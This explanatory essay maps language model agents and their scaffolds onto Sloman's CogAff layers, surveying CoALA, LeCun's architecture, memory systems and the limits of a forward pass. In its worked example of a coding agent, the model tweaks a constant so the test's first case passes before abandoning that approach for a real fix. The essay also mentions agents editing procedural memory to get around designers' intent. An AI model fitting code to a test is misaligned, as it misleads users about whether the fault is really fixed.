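# How language models and their agent scaffolds map onto reactive, deliberative and meta-management layers

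## What are layered architecture schemas, and what are language model agents made of?

In cognitive science and artificial intelligence, an architecture is the way a whole system that perceives, decides and acts is organised. It includes the system's mechanisms, what each one does, and how information and control pass between them. A layered architecture schema groups those mechanisms by function, so that people can compare an insect, a person and a robot in the same terms. The philosopher Aaron Sloman developed one such schema, CogAff, with colleagues and students at the University of Birmingham. In CogAff, reactive processes go straight from a situation to a response, while deliberative processes compare possibilities before choosing one. Meta-management is a layer above both that monitors the system's own thinking and can redirect it.

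A language model agent is a computer program that uses a large language model to work through a task in many steps, such as fixing software or searching the web. Nobody designed these agents to follow CogAff, but their parts seem as though they might fit it: a network that makes quick predictions, text in which the model reasons before it answers, and surrounding programs that have the model check and redo its work. Whether they do fit depends on what the terms mean in CogAff and in language model research, and several of those terms, especially "layer", are easy to misunderstand.

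### The CogAff schema

Sloman sketched the architecture of a whole mind in his 1978 book *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*, and later applied this approach to emotion. He thought researchers kept disagreeing about what emotions are because each was looking at only one part of the phenomenon. He proposed describing the machinery of a mind first, and then defining mental states as states that a given machinery can or cannot get into.

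Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, classifies the mechanisms of an architecture in two ways. One division, which he took from the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, separates perception, central processing and action. The other separates the reactive, deliberative and meta-management layers. Together they give nine kinds of mechanism, since perception and action have layers too. For example, a reflex may need only to detect a flash, whereas a planner needs to see that a bridge is rickety, and a mechanism that handles mental states may need to see that a face is happy. Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, calls the nine boxes a "crude first-draft division", and he expected a richer scheme to replace them.

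CogAff is a general schema for many kinds of mind, so any of its boxes may be empty and the filled ones can be connected in many ways. An insect may have only the reactive layer. Sloman cites termites, which build ventilated mounds with nursery chambers, as evidence of how much that layer can do alone. H-CogAff is one design within the schema, his conjecture about the architecture of a normal adult human. It has all three layers, along with sources of motives, a long-term associative memory and a set of "personae", which are styles of conduct that different situations switch on and off.

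So an agent that lacks something in H-CogAff differs from Sloman's picture of a human being, but may still be an instance of CogAff. Sloman did not mean the schema to cover everything that engineers build. He left out distributed systems of many agents, though he thought CogAff could describe each member of one. Some language model agents are distributed systems in which one model assigns work to others. Treating such a system as a single mind with three layers applies the schema beyond its intended scope.

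### Grades of deliberation

In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), Sloman used "reactive" broadly, for mechanisms that can sense and change both internal and external states. Such a mechanism can learn, and one reaction can set off another, but it cannot represent past or possible situations that it is not sensing, or sequences of actions that it might take. His examples include behaviour-based robots and "systems running feed-forward neural nets". Some researchers reserve the word for systems with no memory. Sloman dismissed that usage as uninteresting, because a system without internal state could not learn or change its goals, and even the simplest organisms do better. He was also surprised to read that a purely reactive robot would be helpless if an obstacle blocked its path, because he had spent years teaching students how such robots get round obstacles.

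Full deliberation requires much more. The system must represent sequences of possible actions, or rival explanations or predictions, then compare them, describe how they differ and choose between them. These representations have to vary in structure. For example, a plan may have two steps or twenty, and one step may contain a smaller plan. The system constructs these representations, rather than just having them triggered by the current input. It holds on to them during what may be a complicated comparison, and can store them for later use. Sloman's 2006 working document, *Requirements for a Fully Deliberative Architecture*, is devoted to the subject. The 2001 paper gives an everyday example: before buying tickets to a conference, he considered and evaluated other ways of getting there. Such "what if" reasoning needs a reusable short-term memory and a store of generalisations about the world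 that are abstract enough to apply to new cases.

Many designs fall between these, including one that Sloman called *proto-deliberative*. In a proto-deliberative system, a single pattern of sensory input activates two or more responses at once, say fighting and fleeing, which compete until one wins. The system has alternatives in some sense, but it never represents them as things it might do and cannot describe how they differ, so Sloman counts it as reactive. He had used "deliberative" to mean choosing between multi-step actions in a formalism with compositional semantics, where the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and their arrangement. Then he met people who used the word for any neural network with a winner-takes-all rule. He did not insist that his boundary was the correct one, but he complained that people who overlook the intermediate cases draw the line in different places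 without knowing it, and then argue without realizing they mean different things. His warning is quite relevant to language models, which choose among alternatives at every step.

### Alarms, filters and concurrency

CogAff has a place for alarms because deliberation can be too slow when, for example, a predator attacks. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, describes an alarm as an always-on module that normally only monitors what is happening, possibly inside the system as well as outside. When it detects a situation that calls for emergency action, it can change what large numbers of other modules are doing, so that an animal freezes, runs, or slows down and examines the scene more thoroughly. To be fast enough, alarms must use pattern matching instead of reasoning. This makes them crude, so they sometimes go off for nothing or miss real dangers.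 Training reduces both kinds of error but doesn't eliminate them.

H-CogAff has an attention filter that keeps alarms from constantly interrupting deliberation. An interruption gets through only if it exceeds the filter's threshold. The threshold rises during urgent and intricate work, though a strong enough alarm can still exceed it. In Sloman's account, setting this threshold is one of meta-management's jobs.

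Sloman insists that these layers only make sense if several processes run at once. He rejects the familiar picture of an agent as a cycle that perceives, thinks, acts and then perceives again. A person's senses and muscles stay coupled to the world the whole time she is awake, even while she is making a decision. The arrows in an architecture diagram should therefore represent information and control flowing between lasting subsystems, not steps in a sequence. *The architectural basis of affective states and processes* (Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz, 2005) describes CogAff as a framework for types of component "operating concurrently with different functional roles". No layer has total control. Deliberation can redirect the eyes, for example, and an alarm can cut deliberation short. Sloman contrasts this with what he calls an Omega architecture, after the shape of the Greek letter, in which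 information enters at the bottom, climbs to a decision-maker at the top, and runs back down to the muscles.

Sloman made two allowances that matter for software. A computer with one processor can still support concurrent processes, because the state of each stays in memory while the others take their turns. He also allowed that continuous monitoring and control are impossible in some domains, because everything in them is discrete and static. His example was most of the internet, where language model agents do much of their work.

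### Management and meta-management

The term "meta-management" comes from Luc Beaudoin, who wrote his doctoral thesis, *Goal Processing in Autonomous Agents* (1994), under Sloman. Deliberation creates problems that more deliberation of the same sort does not solve, such as which strategy to try, how to tell whether it is working, and when to give up. Solving them requires a process that acts on the deliberation itself. For Sloman, meta-management combines introspection with active control. A system must be able to use what it observes about its own processes to speed them up, slow them down, suspend or abort them, or change their priorities, so a system that only records its own reasoning does not qualify.

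Beaudoin, writing as luccogzest in *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?*, distinguishes management from meta-management. Management includes deciding whether to deliberate, allocating attention, selecting strategies, scheduling activities, monitoring progress and interrupting unproductive thinking. Meta-management monitors and redirects the management processes themselves. Beaudoin's management overlaps with Sloman's meta-management, since Sloman would count interrupting unproductive thinking as meta-management. A workable test is to look at what the process controls. Someone who decides to go to the bank before the chemist is managing her errands. If she notices that she has spent twenty minutes on the order of the errands and makes herself stop, she is managing her management. Much of what an agent's software does is coordination at the management level, which is easy to mistake for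 meta-management.

Counting any inspection of internal state as self-consciousness also sets the bar too low. Any program with a conditional test inspects its own state, if only to check whether two registers hold the same value, so every non-trivial program would qualify. Sloman says the information in these cases is low-level and is lost as soon as the program has made its choice. In his account, non-trivial introspection needs subsystems that observe the others while they are running and produce high-level descriptions of them, such as that a problem is hard or that the last ten minutes have brought the solution no nearer. The descriptions have to last so that the system can compare its condition at different times. Few AI systems had anything like this when he wrote, but he named HACKER, a program Gerald Sussman described in 1975, as an early exception.

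No system can monitor everything in itself, because each monitor would need another to monitor it, without end. But meta-management can be shared among several monitors rather than assigned to a single one at the top. Catriona Kennedy, another of Sloman's students, built a software protection system in which several monitors watched for intruders and also watched one another. Each could restore another's original code if it was damaged, so an intruder had to disable all of them at the same time to escape detection.

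### From tokens to agents

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next place. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its probability is

*p*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *T*, the temperature, is a setting: low values pile the probability onto the leading candidates, and high values spread it out. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities. The program adds that token to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A model writes a word, an essay or a computer program in this way, one token at a time.

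A forward pass is one run of the model, from the input to a prediction of the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of transformer blocks, often several dozen. Each block has an attention step, which brings each position information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each position separately. The block adds its results to the vectors and passes them up. The model computes its scores for the next token from the last vector at the top of the stack. Within a pass, information moves only upwards through the stack, and the number of blocks does not change with the difficulty of the question.

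Engineers usually call these blocks "layers", and the word invites a bad mistake. An architectural layer in Sloman's sense is a class of processes with a common function. A transformer block is a stage in a calculation, and every block in the stack has much the same form. Block 60 does not supervise block 10 merely because it comes later, and it has no means of reaching back to change what block 10 has done in that pass, whereas CogAff depends on traffic in both directions. Training may well lead different blocks to do different work, but that is something to find out by experiment, and their place in the stack does not reveal it. (Robot engineers have a third use for the word, for control systems that separate slow planning from fast movement.)

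The text so far carries the model's state from one pass to the next. Implementations also save vectors from earlier positions for later passes to use, but these could be recomputed from the same text. The text has to fit into the context window, the largest number of tokens that the model can take in at once. Anything outside the window can affect the output only if training has left a trace of it in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the network calculates. The weights do not change in ordinary use.

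Each new token becomes part of the input, so a model can write down intermediate steps and then use them. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write that 17 times 20 is 340 and that 17 times 4 is 68, then use both numbers to produce the answer, 408. Text that the model writes to work towards an answer is called a chain of thought. It makes longer calculations possible, because each extra token brings another pass that can build on the earlier ones. Developers of reasoning models, which became common after OpenAI released o1 in 2024, train for this directly, usually with reinforcement learning that often rewards the model for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. These models' chains of thought can run to many thousands of tokens and include false starts, checks and changes of approach.

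A scaffold, also called a harness, is a program that turns a model into an agent by calling it repeatedly, keeping state between calls and running tools. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The scaffold assembles an input from its standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model writes some reasoning and then a request to run the test. The scaffold runs it, adds the error message to the text and calls the model again. Over the next few calls, the model requests a file, proposes a change and requests another test. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit on calls. If the text is close to filling the context window, a memory module can replace old material with a summary, or save notes to a file and fetch them later.

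Developers add other components to this basic loop. In a reflection loop, a model criticises a draft, often its own, and then revises it. An orchestrator divides a large task, assigns the parts to several model calls or agents, and determines what happens next. The orchestrator may be a model or a short conventional program.

In its simplest form, this is the cycle that Sloman rejected. The model and the tools take turns running, and an alarm can interrupt a chain of thought only if a separate process monitors it. More elaborate scaffolds run several agents or monitors at the same time, so how far an agent meets the concurrency requirement depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

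### The naive mapping

The obvious way to match language model agents to these layers is to call a forward pass reactive, a chain of thought deliberative, and reflection loops and orchestrators meta-management.

Language model agents match the three layers in several ways. A forward pass is one run of a feed-forward computation, which Sloman classed as reactive. The choice of the next token closely resembles his winner-takes-all competition, with some randomness added. At the deliberative layer, a chain of thought can set out alternatives of any length and structure, in a language with compositional semantics, and keep them available for comparison. At the meta-management layer, a critic that sends back a draft, or an orchestrator that abandons a failing line of work, appears to monitor and intervene.

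This mapping pairs components with layers by resemblance, but Sloman's definitions concern what processes do. Pairing a single forward pass with the reactive layer fails if the network can represent and compare possible continuations within that pass, before writing any of them. Pairing chain of thought with the deliberative layer requires the written comparison to determine the answer. A model that had in effect already fixed its answer before writing out the options would be producing text about deliberation, not deliberating. Pairing the scaffold with meta-management can also fail. A scaffold that stops after twenty calls only tests a counter, which is a trivial form of introspection, and an orchestrator that hands out subtasks may be doing management but not meta-management. Nor can each component belong strictly to one layer, because forward passes produce every token of both a chain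 of thought and a critic's verdict. This is consistent with Sloman's view that all deliberative mechanisms must be implemented in reactive ones, but it means that the same network may take part in all three kinds of process.

Good performance cannot settle these questions. Sloman argued that infinitely many architectures could produce any given lifetime of behaviour. A purely reactive system could in principle do everything a person does if it had a stored reaction for every case, though he thought the brain required would probably not fit in the physical universe. Beaudoin's luccogzest essay makes the same point about present-day AI. Two systems may plan equally well even though one constructs and evaluates alternative futures while the other relies on learned statistical regularities. Sloman thought designers were better placed than psychologists to know what goes on inside a system, because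 they could derive it from the design. This is partly true of language model agents. Anyone with the code can read what a scaffold does, but a model's developers specified its blocks and its training, and they have to discover by experiment what the network learned to do with them. The naive mapping is therefore a hypothesis, and testing it requires examining mechanisms as well as results.

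## How do existing frameworks describe language agents?

Builders of language agents usually talk about memory, tools, actions and planning, and rarely sort the parts into reactive, deliberative and meta-management processes. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) organizes this vocabulary in a framework called CoALA. At the time, each new agent came with its own terms for what it did, which made agents hard to compare. CoALA draws on cognitive architectures, the computer models of thinking that researchers have built for decades, especially Soar. Like CogAff, it describes whole agents rather than single abilities, but it divides them differently.

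### The model as a production system

Soar runs on productions, which are rules that pair a condition with an action. The idea began in the theory of computation, with rules for rewriting strings of symbols. For example, the rule

*XYZ* → *XWZ*

permits anyone who has the string *XYZ* to replace it with *XWZ*. A set of such rules fixes which strings can come out of a given starting point. It doesn't determine which rule to apply when several fit, so a working program also needs what computer scientists call control flow.

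A set of rules can work as a program if the rules have an order of priority. Sumers and colleagues give an example in which three rules divide a row of strokes by five. The first rule removes five strokes and adds one to a tally, and it takes priority whenever at least five strokes remain. With eleven strokes, it applies twice, and then a lower-priority rule stops the program with a tally of two and one stroke left over. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon later used such rules, called productions, to model human problem solving, with conditions that referred to an agent's goals and surroundings. In their thermostat example, one rule turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off.

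A language model can be seen as a production system too. If *X* is the prompt and *Y* a continuation, a call to the model applies the production

*X* → *X Y*

The model allows a vast number of continuations and gives each a probability, *P*(*Y* | *X*). A call draws one of them. Since the model writes one token at a time, this probability is a product over the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on that make up *Y*:

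*P*(*Y* | *X*) = ∏ₜ *P*(*y*ₜ | *X*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Prompting methods are then short sequences of productions. Answering a question *Q* directly is *Q* → *Q A*. In self-critique, the model answers, writes a critique *C*, and answers again: *Q* → *Q A* → *Q A C* → *Q A C A*. The control flow comes from whatever arranges these calls to the model.

Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is loose in one respect. People can read Soar's rules, but they can't read a model's billions of parameters as rules, and random sampling makes the model's behaviour even harder to analyse. The advantage of a model is that nobody has to write its rules by hand, a task that had helped to discourage AI researchers from using cognitive architectures.

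CoALA treats a call as one production. Each factor in the product above takes one forward pass, so a single call may involve thousands of passes and contain an entire chain of thought. In the naive mapping, the passes are reactive and the text is deliberative, but both occur within one production, which CoALA does not divide any further.

### Memory, actions and the decision cycle

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so an agent has to keep its information somewhere else. CoALA has four kinds of memory:

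- Working memory holds what the agent needs for its current decision, such as recent observations, goals and the results of reasoning. It lasts across calls. The scaffold builds each prompt from part of it and sorts the model's output back into it.
- Episodic memory holds records of earlier experience, such as a log of events or the moves of a past game.
- Semantic memory holds facts about the world and about the agent itself.
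- Procedural memory holds knowledge of how to do things. Some of it is in the model's weights and some in the agent's code.

Episodic and semantic memory can start out empty, but a designer has to supply some procedural memory for the agent to run. Sumers and colleagues regard letting an agent write to procedural memory as much riskier than letting it write to the other two, because the agent may introduce bugs or get around what its designers intended.

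External actions, which CoALA calls grounding, affect the world outside the agent. They include moving a robot, talking to a person and using a website. Internal actions work on the agent's own memory, and CoALA defines them by where information moves. Retrieval copies information from long-term memory into working memory. Reasoning uses the model to read working memory and write something new there. Learning writes to long-term memory, which includes saving a note, retraining the model and editing the agent's code.

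The agent chooses among these actions in a repeating cycle. It proposes one or more candidates, evaluates them, selects one and executes it, then observes the result and starts again. Reasoning and retrieval do the planning, which leads to either a grounding action or a learning action. The evaluation can rely on fixed rules, on values learned from experience or on the model's own judgement. If no candidate is good enough, the agent can go back and propose others. Many agents skip some of these stages, as the classification of three well-known ones shows:

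| Agent | Long-term memory it can write to | External actions | Internal actions | Decision stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | None | Digital | Reasoning | Propose |
| Voyager | Procedural | Digital | Reasoning, retrieval, learning | Propose |
| Generative Agents | Episodic and semantic | Digital, and with other agents | Reasoning, retrieval, learning | Propose |

ReAct alternates reasoning steps with actions. Voyager plays Minecraft and saves working code to a library of skills, where a skill for fighting zombies can call a simpler one for making a sword. Generative Agents are characters in a simulated world who log events, draw general conclusions from them and plan their days. The three differ in memory, but each chooses a single action without a separate stage for comparing it with alternatives. Sumers and colleagues found that most agents of the time also lacked this stage.

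### Where CoALA and the three layers come apart

CoALA's decision stages are its closest match to Sloman's distinction between reactive and deliberative processes, but the match is poor. SayCan, a kitchen robot that Sumers and colleagues also classify, has an evaluation stage that scores a fixed list of 551 skills, such as finding an apple, and it carries out the highest-scoring one. It never constructs alternatives or describes how they differ, so it seems closer to Sloman's proto-deliberative systems than to his deliberative ones. ReAct has no evaluation stage, but it might compare several plans at length in the text of its single reasoning step.

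CoALA's category of reasoning is even broader. It includes summarizing a web page, comparing two ways to repair a program, and concluding that the agent has been wasting its time. All three read from and write to working memory. But summarizing a page may be reactive, while comparing repairs looks deliberative and recognizing wasted time looks like meta-management. CoALA has no separate category for meta-management. Sumers and colleagues left metareasoning, which would adjust how much an agent plans according to how useful planning is, to future work. They also knew of no language agent that learned new decision-making procedures.

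This isn't a fault in a framework meant for designing agents. A developer of a shopping assistant can use CoALA to decide that the assistant should remember each customer's purchases and should not be able to edit the stock list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls CoALA a "design language". Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) consider it incomplete even for design, because it left open how to build the agents it describes. Their paper, *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, which shares an author, Thomas Griffiths, with CoALA, suggests copying the steps of existing psychological models and algorithms.

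Their templates are graphs in which each node is a model or a tool and each arrow passes text to the next node. One example is a six-module planner, inspired by the prefrontal cortex, that includes an error monitor. Separate branches can run in parallel, but a module starts only when the ones that feed it have finished. A monitor in such a graph can therefore reject a finished plan but can't interrupt a planner that is still working, whereas meta-management in CogAff could.

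Some later frameworks add the kinds of control that CoALA lacks. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) starts with perception, memory, reasoning and action, then adds reflection, collaboration and governance based on experience with deployed agents. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) comes closer to Sloman's architecture by proposing a monitor and a controller. These depend on four other capacities, such as tracking the state of a task and revising a plan after feedback, because they monitor those capacities.

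*Think Fast and Slow* (2026) sorts the steps of a run, rather than the parts of an agent, into four levels. These range from instinctive response, with no explicit reasoning, to strategic evaluation. Sorting by step fits Sloman's definitions better because the same model can respond by habit at one moment and deliberate at the next. However, instructing a model to respond at a certain level doesn't guarantee that the corresponding process occurs inside it.

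### Two modes and a configurator

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposed an architecture that resembles the three layers more than CoALA does. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, designed it for a machine that learns how the world works, with no language model at its centre. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes its six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts later states. A cost module computes a single number for how bad a state is for the agent. An actor proposes actions, a short-term memory tracks states and costs, and a configurator prepares the other modules for the task.

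The agent can operate in two modes, as VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* explains. Mode 1 is fast and goes directly from perception to action. Mode 2 is slower and uses the world model. In the slower mode, the actor searches for a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ with the lowest predicted total cost:

minimise Σₜ *C*(*s*ₜ), where *s*ₜ = *W*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the state after step *t*, *W* is the world model and *C* is the cost. The agent carries out only the first action in the best sequence and can then repeat the process from the new state. (This is the simplest version, since LeCun wanted a world model that could represent several possible futures.)

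Mode 1 is reactive in Sloman's sense. Mode 2 meets much of his standard for deliberation, because the agent represents sequences of actions it has not taken and compares them to decide what to do. But at least in this outline, the agent compares plans by reducing each one to a number, without describing how they differ.

The configurator is harder to place. Meta AI describes its job as executive control. If the task is to drive in a nail and there is no hammer, the configurator would set perception to look for heavy, solid objects and have the actor plan around using one. Preparing for a task in this way falls under what Beaudoin calls management. The configurator also receives information from the other modules, so it could in principle detect that planning was going badly and change how the agent plans, which would be meta-management. But the outline doesn't require it to monitor planning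 in this way, and the proposal left open how to build and train it. Part of the cost module is hard-wired to register damage to the agent, but the module supplies a number for the agent to minimise and has no stated power to interrupt, so it is no substitute for an alarm.

Knowles, Witbrock and colleagues (2023), in *A Proposal for a Language Model Based Cognitive Architecture*, proposed a system of language models that combines fast and slow thinking, but had not yet built it. Its "Thought Module" would answer a question like 2 + 2 at once. If no answer came easily, the same module would produce plans, intermediate steps and comments on its own progress, and store them in working memory. Knowles and colleagues describe all of these thoughts as related to metacognition. Most of them are not meta-management by Beaudoin's test, because a plan for solving a task is about the task, not about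 the system's thinking.

In 2025, Robert Wray, James Kirk and John Laird (one of Soar's creators) studied cognitive design patterns, which are combinations of process and representation that different research groups arrived at more or less independently. The split between a short-term working memory and a long-term store, for example, recurs across architectures. The researchers checked which patterns from older systems also appear in language model agents, and used the missing ones to predict where those agents would fall short. This seems to me a more testable use of the older work than assigning an entire agent to layers, since someone can find a pattern missing from an agent and check whether the predicted weakness follows.

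### What memory modules write, retrieve and forget

The same label can hide large differences between agents. For example, Fan and Lan (2026) point out in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* that "memory" may refer to a saved checkpoint, an event log, a searchable store, the active context or a library of skills.

The simplest memory method barely needs a module, because the chatbot's software just pastes the conversation so far into each new prompt and truncates it when it grows too long. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) report that this works quite well, but the computation needed for attention rises with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text roughly quadruples it. A program can shorten the text by dropping words the model can do without, or replace text with learned vectors that take up a tenth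 or even a hundredth of the space. People cannot read these vectors, which makes the agent harder to check. Developers could also train each new piece of information into the model's weights, but this is too slow for most applications.

Agents that work for longer store memories outside the context window. They can search these memories by exact words or by meaning. Searching by meaning uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Relevance alone is often a poor guide to what an agent needs. Generative Agents combines relevance with scores for how recent a memory is and how important the model judged it to be.

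Researchers paid less attention to forgetting at first. Sumers and colleagues noted in 2023 that few agents modified or deleted what they had stored. If an agent only adds to its memory, outdated facts will accumulate, and a similarity search can return an outdated fact as easily as its replacement.

Models have gained more control over these operations. In MemGPT, from 2023, the model reads and writes an external store by calling functions. The MemGPT paper compares this arrangement to an operating system. A later system, A-mem, attaches a description of the context to each memory. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the weakness of this approach is that the model has to manage its memory without any training in how to do it well.

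Researchers began to supply that training in 2025 with reinforcement learning. In Mem1, the agent rewrites a short summary of its state after every interaction. The summary never gets longer, so the agent must keep choosing what to leave out, and the training rewards it for consolidating information well. Mem-α also uses reinforcement learning to teach an agent to use memory. AgeMem (2026) makes storing and retrieving part of the agent's policy, the learned rule for choosing all its actions, and trains it in three stages to handle short-term and long-term memory together.

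### Which layer does memory serve?

Memory can serve any of the three layers, since even Sloman's reactive systems have internal state. The same store could hold facts about a task, options being compared and descriptions of the agent's own thinking, so the layer it serves depends on how the agent uses it.

An agent might store a note that its last three repairs failed for the same reason. If the scaffold pastes the note into the prompt because it shares some words with the current task, the retrieval is reactive. If the model then uses the note to choose between two repairs, that is deliberation. The note serves meta-management only if it leads the agent to change how it looks for repairs. A trained memory policy is harder to classify, because choosing what to remember resembles meta-management, but after enough training an agent may do it by habit, without comparing alternatives.

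In CoALA, an agent's working memory is broader than the context window. It persists between calls to the model, and the prompt contains only part of it. For example, a scaffold might keep a list of ten unfinished jobs in working memory and show the model one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, however, equates working memory with the context window when it summarises CoALA.

Beaudoin's luccogzest essay objects to equating a model's context window with human working memory. Both make information temporarily available, but a person's working memory is connected to her perception, action, motives, attention and long-term memory, and to a life that continues after the task. He adds that experts rely on what psychologist Anders Ericsson called long-term working memory. For example, years of practice organise a physician's knowledge so that she can recall the relevant part when she needs it,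 without holding everything about a case in mind at once. AI systems can retrieve information from databases and from their own parameters, but in Beaudoin's view they don't ordinarily build up knowledge this well integrated through a continuous life of self-directed activity.

This argument is strongest against a model on its own. A scaffold can connect the context window to tools, stored goals and old notes, and a trained memory policy might in time resemble an expert's habits of recall. Beaudoin doesn't think the gap is permanent, but he is right that storage is the easier part. People remind themselves of things because an intention has little influence on what they do unless it comes back to mind at the right moment. Similarly, if an agent writes "check the backup before deleting anything" in a file, the note is useless unless something brings it into the window before the deletion.

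### A coding agent repairs a failing test

Suppose a hotel's booking program has a function that counts the nights in a stay, and its test fails. The test expects 2 nights for 30 April to 2 May and 3 nights for 30 January to 2 February. The function returns −28 for the first stay because it subtracts the arrival day of the month from the departure day. A current model would probably fix this at once, but a clumsier run shows more of the steps.

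| Step | In CoALA | In the three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The scaffold puts its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request into a prompt. | Code in procedural memory builds a prompt from working memory | Reactive: a fixed routine |
| 2. The model asks to run the test. The scaffold runs it and adds the result, −28, to the text. | Propose one grounding action, execute it, observe | Probably reactive, since running the test first is a habit; deliberative if the model weighed other ways to start |
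| 3. The scaffold finds an old note that the project has a library for handling dates. | Retrieval from semantic memory | Reactive if a word match triggered the search; part of deliberation if the model worked out what it needed and asked |
| 4. The model reads the function, considers whether the function or the test is wrong, and blames the function. | Grounding to read the file, then reasoning | Deliberative, if the comparison settled the matter |
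| 5. The model adds 31 to negative results and gets 3 for the first stay. It changes 31 to 30. The first stay is now right, but the second comes out as 2. | Two rounds of propose, execute and observe | Management in Beaudoin's sense; either reactive or deliberative in Sloman's |
| 6. The model writes that it is adjusting a number to suit the test, drops the approach, and uses the library to subtract whole dates. | Reasoning, then grounding | Meta-management, if the remark about its method caused the change |
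| 7. The test passes, and the agent saves a note about the bug. | Learning: a write to semantic memory | Uncertain until the agent uses the note |
| 8. The model gives its final answer and the scaffold stops. | The decision procedure ends | Management by the model; a reactive check by the scaffold |

CoALA also has uncertain cases, because Sumers and colleagues draw the boundary between an agent and its environment partly according to what the agent controls. Running the test is an internal reasoning action if it happens in a virtual environment inside the agent, but it is grounding if it happens on an outside machine. Step 2 could therefore change category just because someone moved the test to another computer, with no change in how the model thinks. Similarly, a copy of the program may count as the agent's memory if only the agent can edit it, but it belongs to the environment if other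 programmers edit it too.

The uncertainty about layers, by contrast, is about causes. Step 4 is reasoning in CoALA whether or not the written comparison affected the outcome. It is deliberation only if the comparison did affect the outcome, and we can't tell that from the transcript alone.

The three layers would be most useful at step 6, if they apply. CoALA classifies steps 4 and 6 in the same way, although the model is thinking about a bug in step 4 and about its own way of working in step 6. But the same change of course could have other causes. A rule in the scaffold might insert an instruction to reconsider after two failed attempts. That would be a counter with a fixed response, closer to an alarm than to meta-management, although the instruction might prompt the model to examine its method. Or the training data may contain so many programmers giving up after a second failed patch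 that the model does the same out of habit, and its remark about its method has no effect on what it does.

An experimenter could test this by running the agent many times from the same point and deleting the remark in half the runs before the model continues. If the model goes back to adjusting the number more often without the remark, the remark helped cause the switch to the date library. If it switches just as often, the remark was unnecessary, and the cause was either elsewhere in the text or inside the forward passes.

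## Is a single forward pass merely reactive?

If deleting an agent's remark doesn't change what it does next, part of the explanation may lie inside the forward passes. A popular view likens a language model that answers without writing out its reasoning to human intuition, or "System 1", psychologists' name for fast, automatic thinking. On this view, a forward pass is unlikely to do anything elaborate.

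### Language models as intuition

The cognitive scientist Ron Sun has defended this view in detail. His cognitive architecture, Clarion, has subsystems for action, for reasoning and memory, for motivation and for metacognition. Each has an implicit level, which is a neural network, and an explicit level made of symbols and rules. In *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, Sun (2024) puts language models on the implicit level. He thinks they correspond to intuition in reasoning and to instinct in action.

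His main argument is that language models share the traits of human intuition, which works by association and similarity, uses statistical patterns, develops through repeated experience and needs no step-by-step control. He argues that they also make some of the same mistakes. In one experiment he cites, a model correctly predicted other people's false beliefs 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for human subjects. In another, a model reasoned more accurately when the logically correct conclusion was also believable.

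Similar mistakes are weak evidence of similar architectures if, as Sloman argued, many architectures can produce the same behaviour. Sun takes the opposite view, that a system showing a reasonably broad range of intuitive behaviour probably has intuition. But even if he is right, an implicit process isn't necessarily reactive. Sun separates implicit from explicit processes largely by whether they are symbolic, precise and open to conscious access, whereas Sloman separates reactive from deliberative ones by whether they construct and compare alternatives, which an unconscious process might do.

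In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024), Sun observes that people voice an intuition a word at a time, apparently without planning the wording or sentence structure, and he finds this highly similar to how models write. Experiments can test whether models really write this way. Asked whether models could ever do more than intuition, Sun answers "no" for existing models and "maybe" eventually. He would still prefer a separate symbolic system, partly because people could inspect and control it.

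### What a fixed depth rules out

Complexity theory sets a limit on what a forward pass can compute, and no amount of training can remove it. The limit is described in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into output bits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth, the longest path from input to output, stays constant as the input grows. The number of gates can grow, but only polynomially (as *n*² or *n*³ does, for example). These circuits have AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. Without threshold gates, the class shrinks to AC⁰.

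A transformer also has a fixed depth. A longer prompt makes it wider but adds no blocks. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. The proofs depend on how precisely the network stores its numbers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that the limit tightens to AC⁰ if the precision is constant, but leaves open whether TC⁰ is an exact limit for some kinds of floating-point arithmetic in which precision grows with the input. However, *Let Me Think!* (2025) draws on a proof that TC⁰ functions can approximate any transformer of bounded depth with vanishingly small error.

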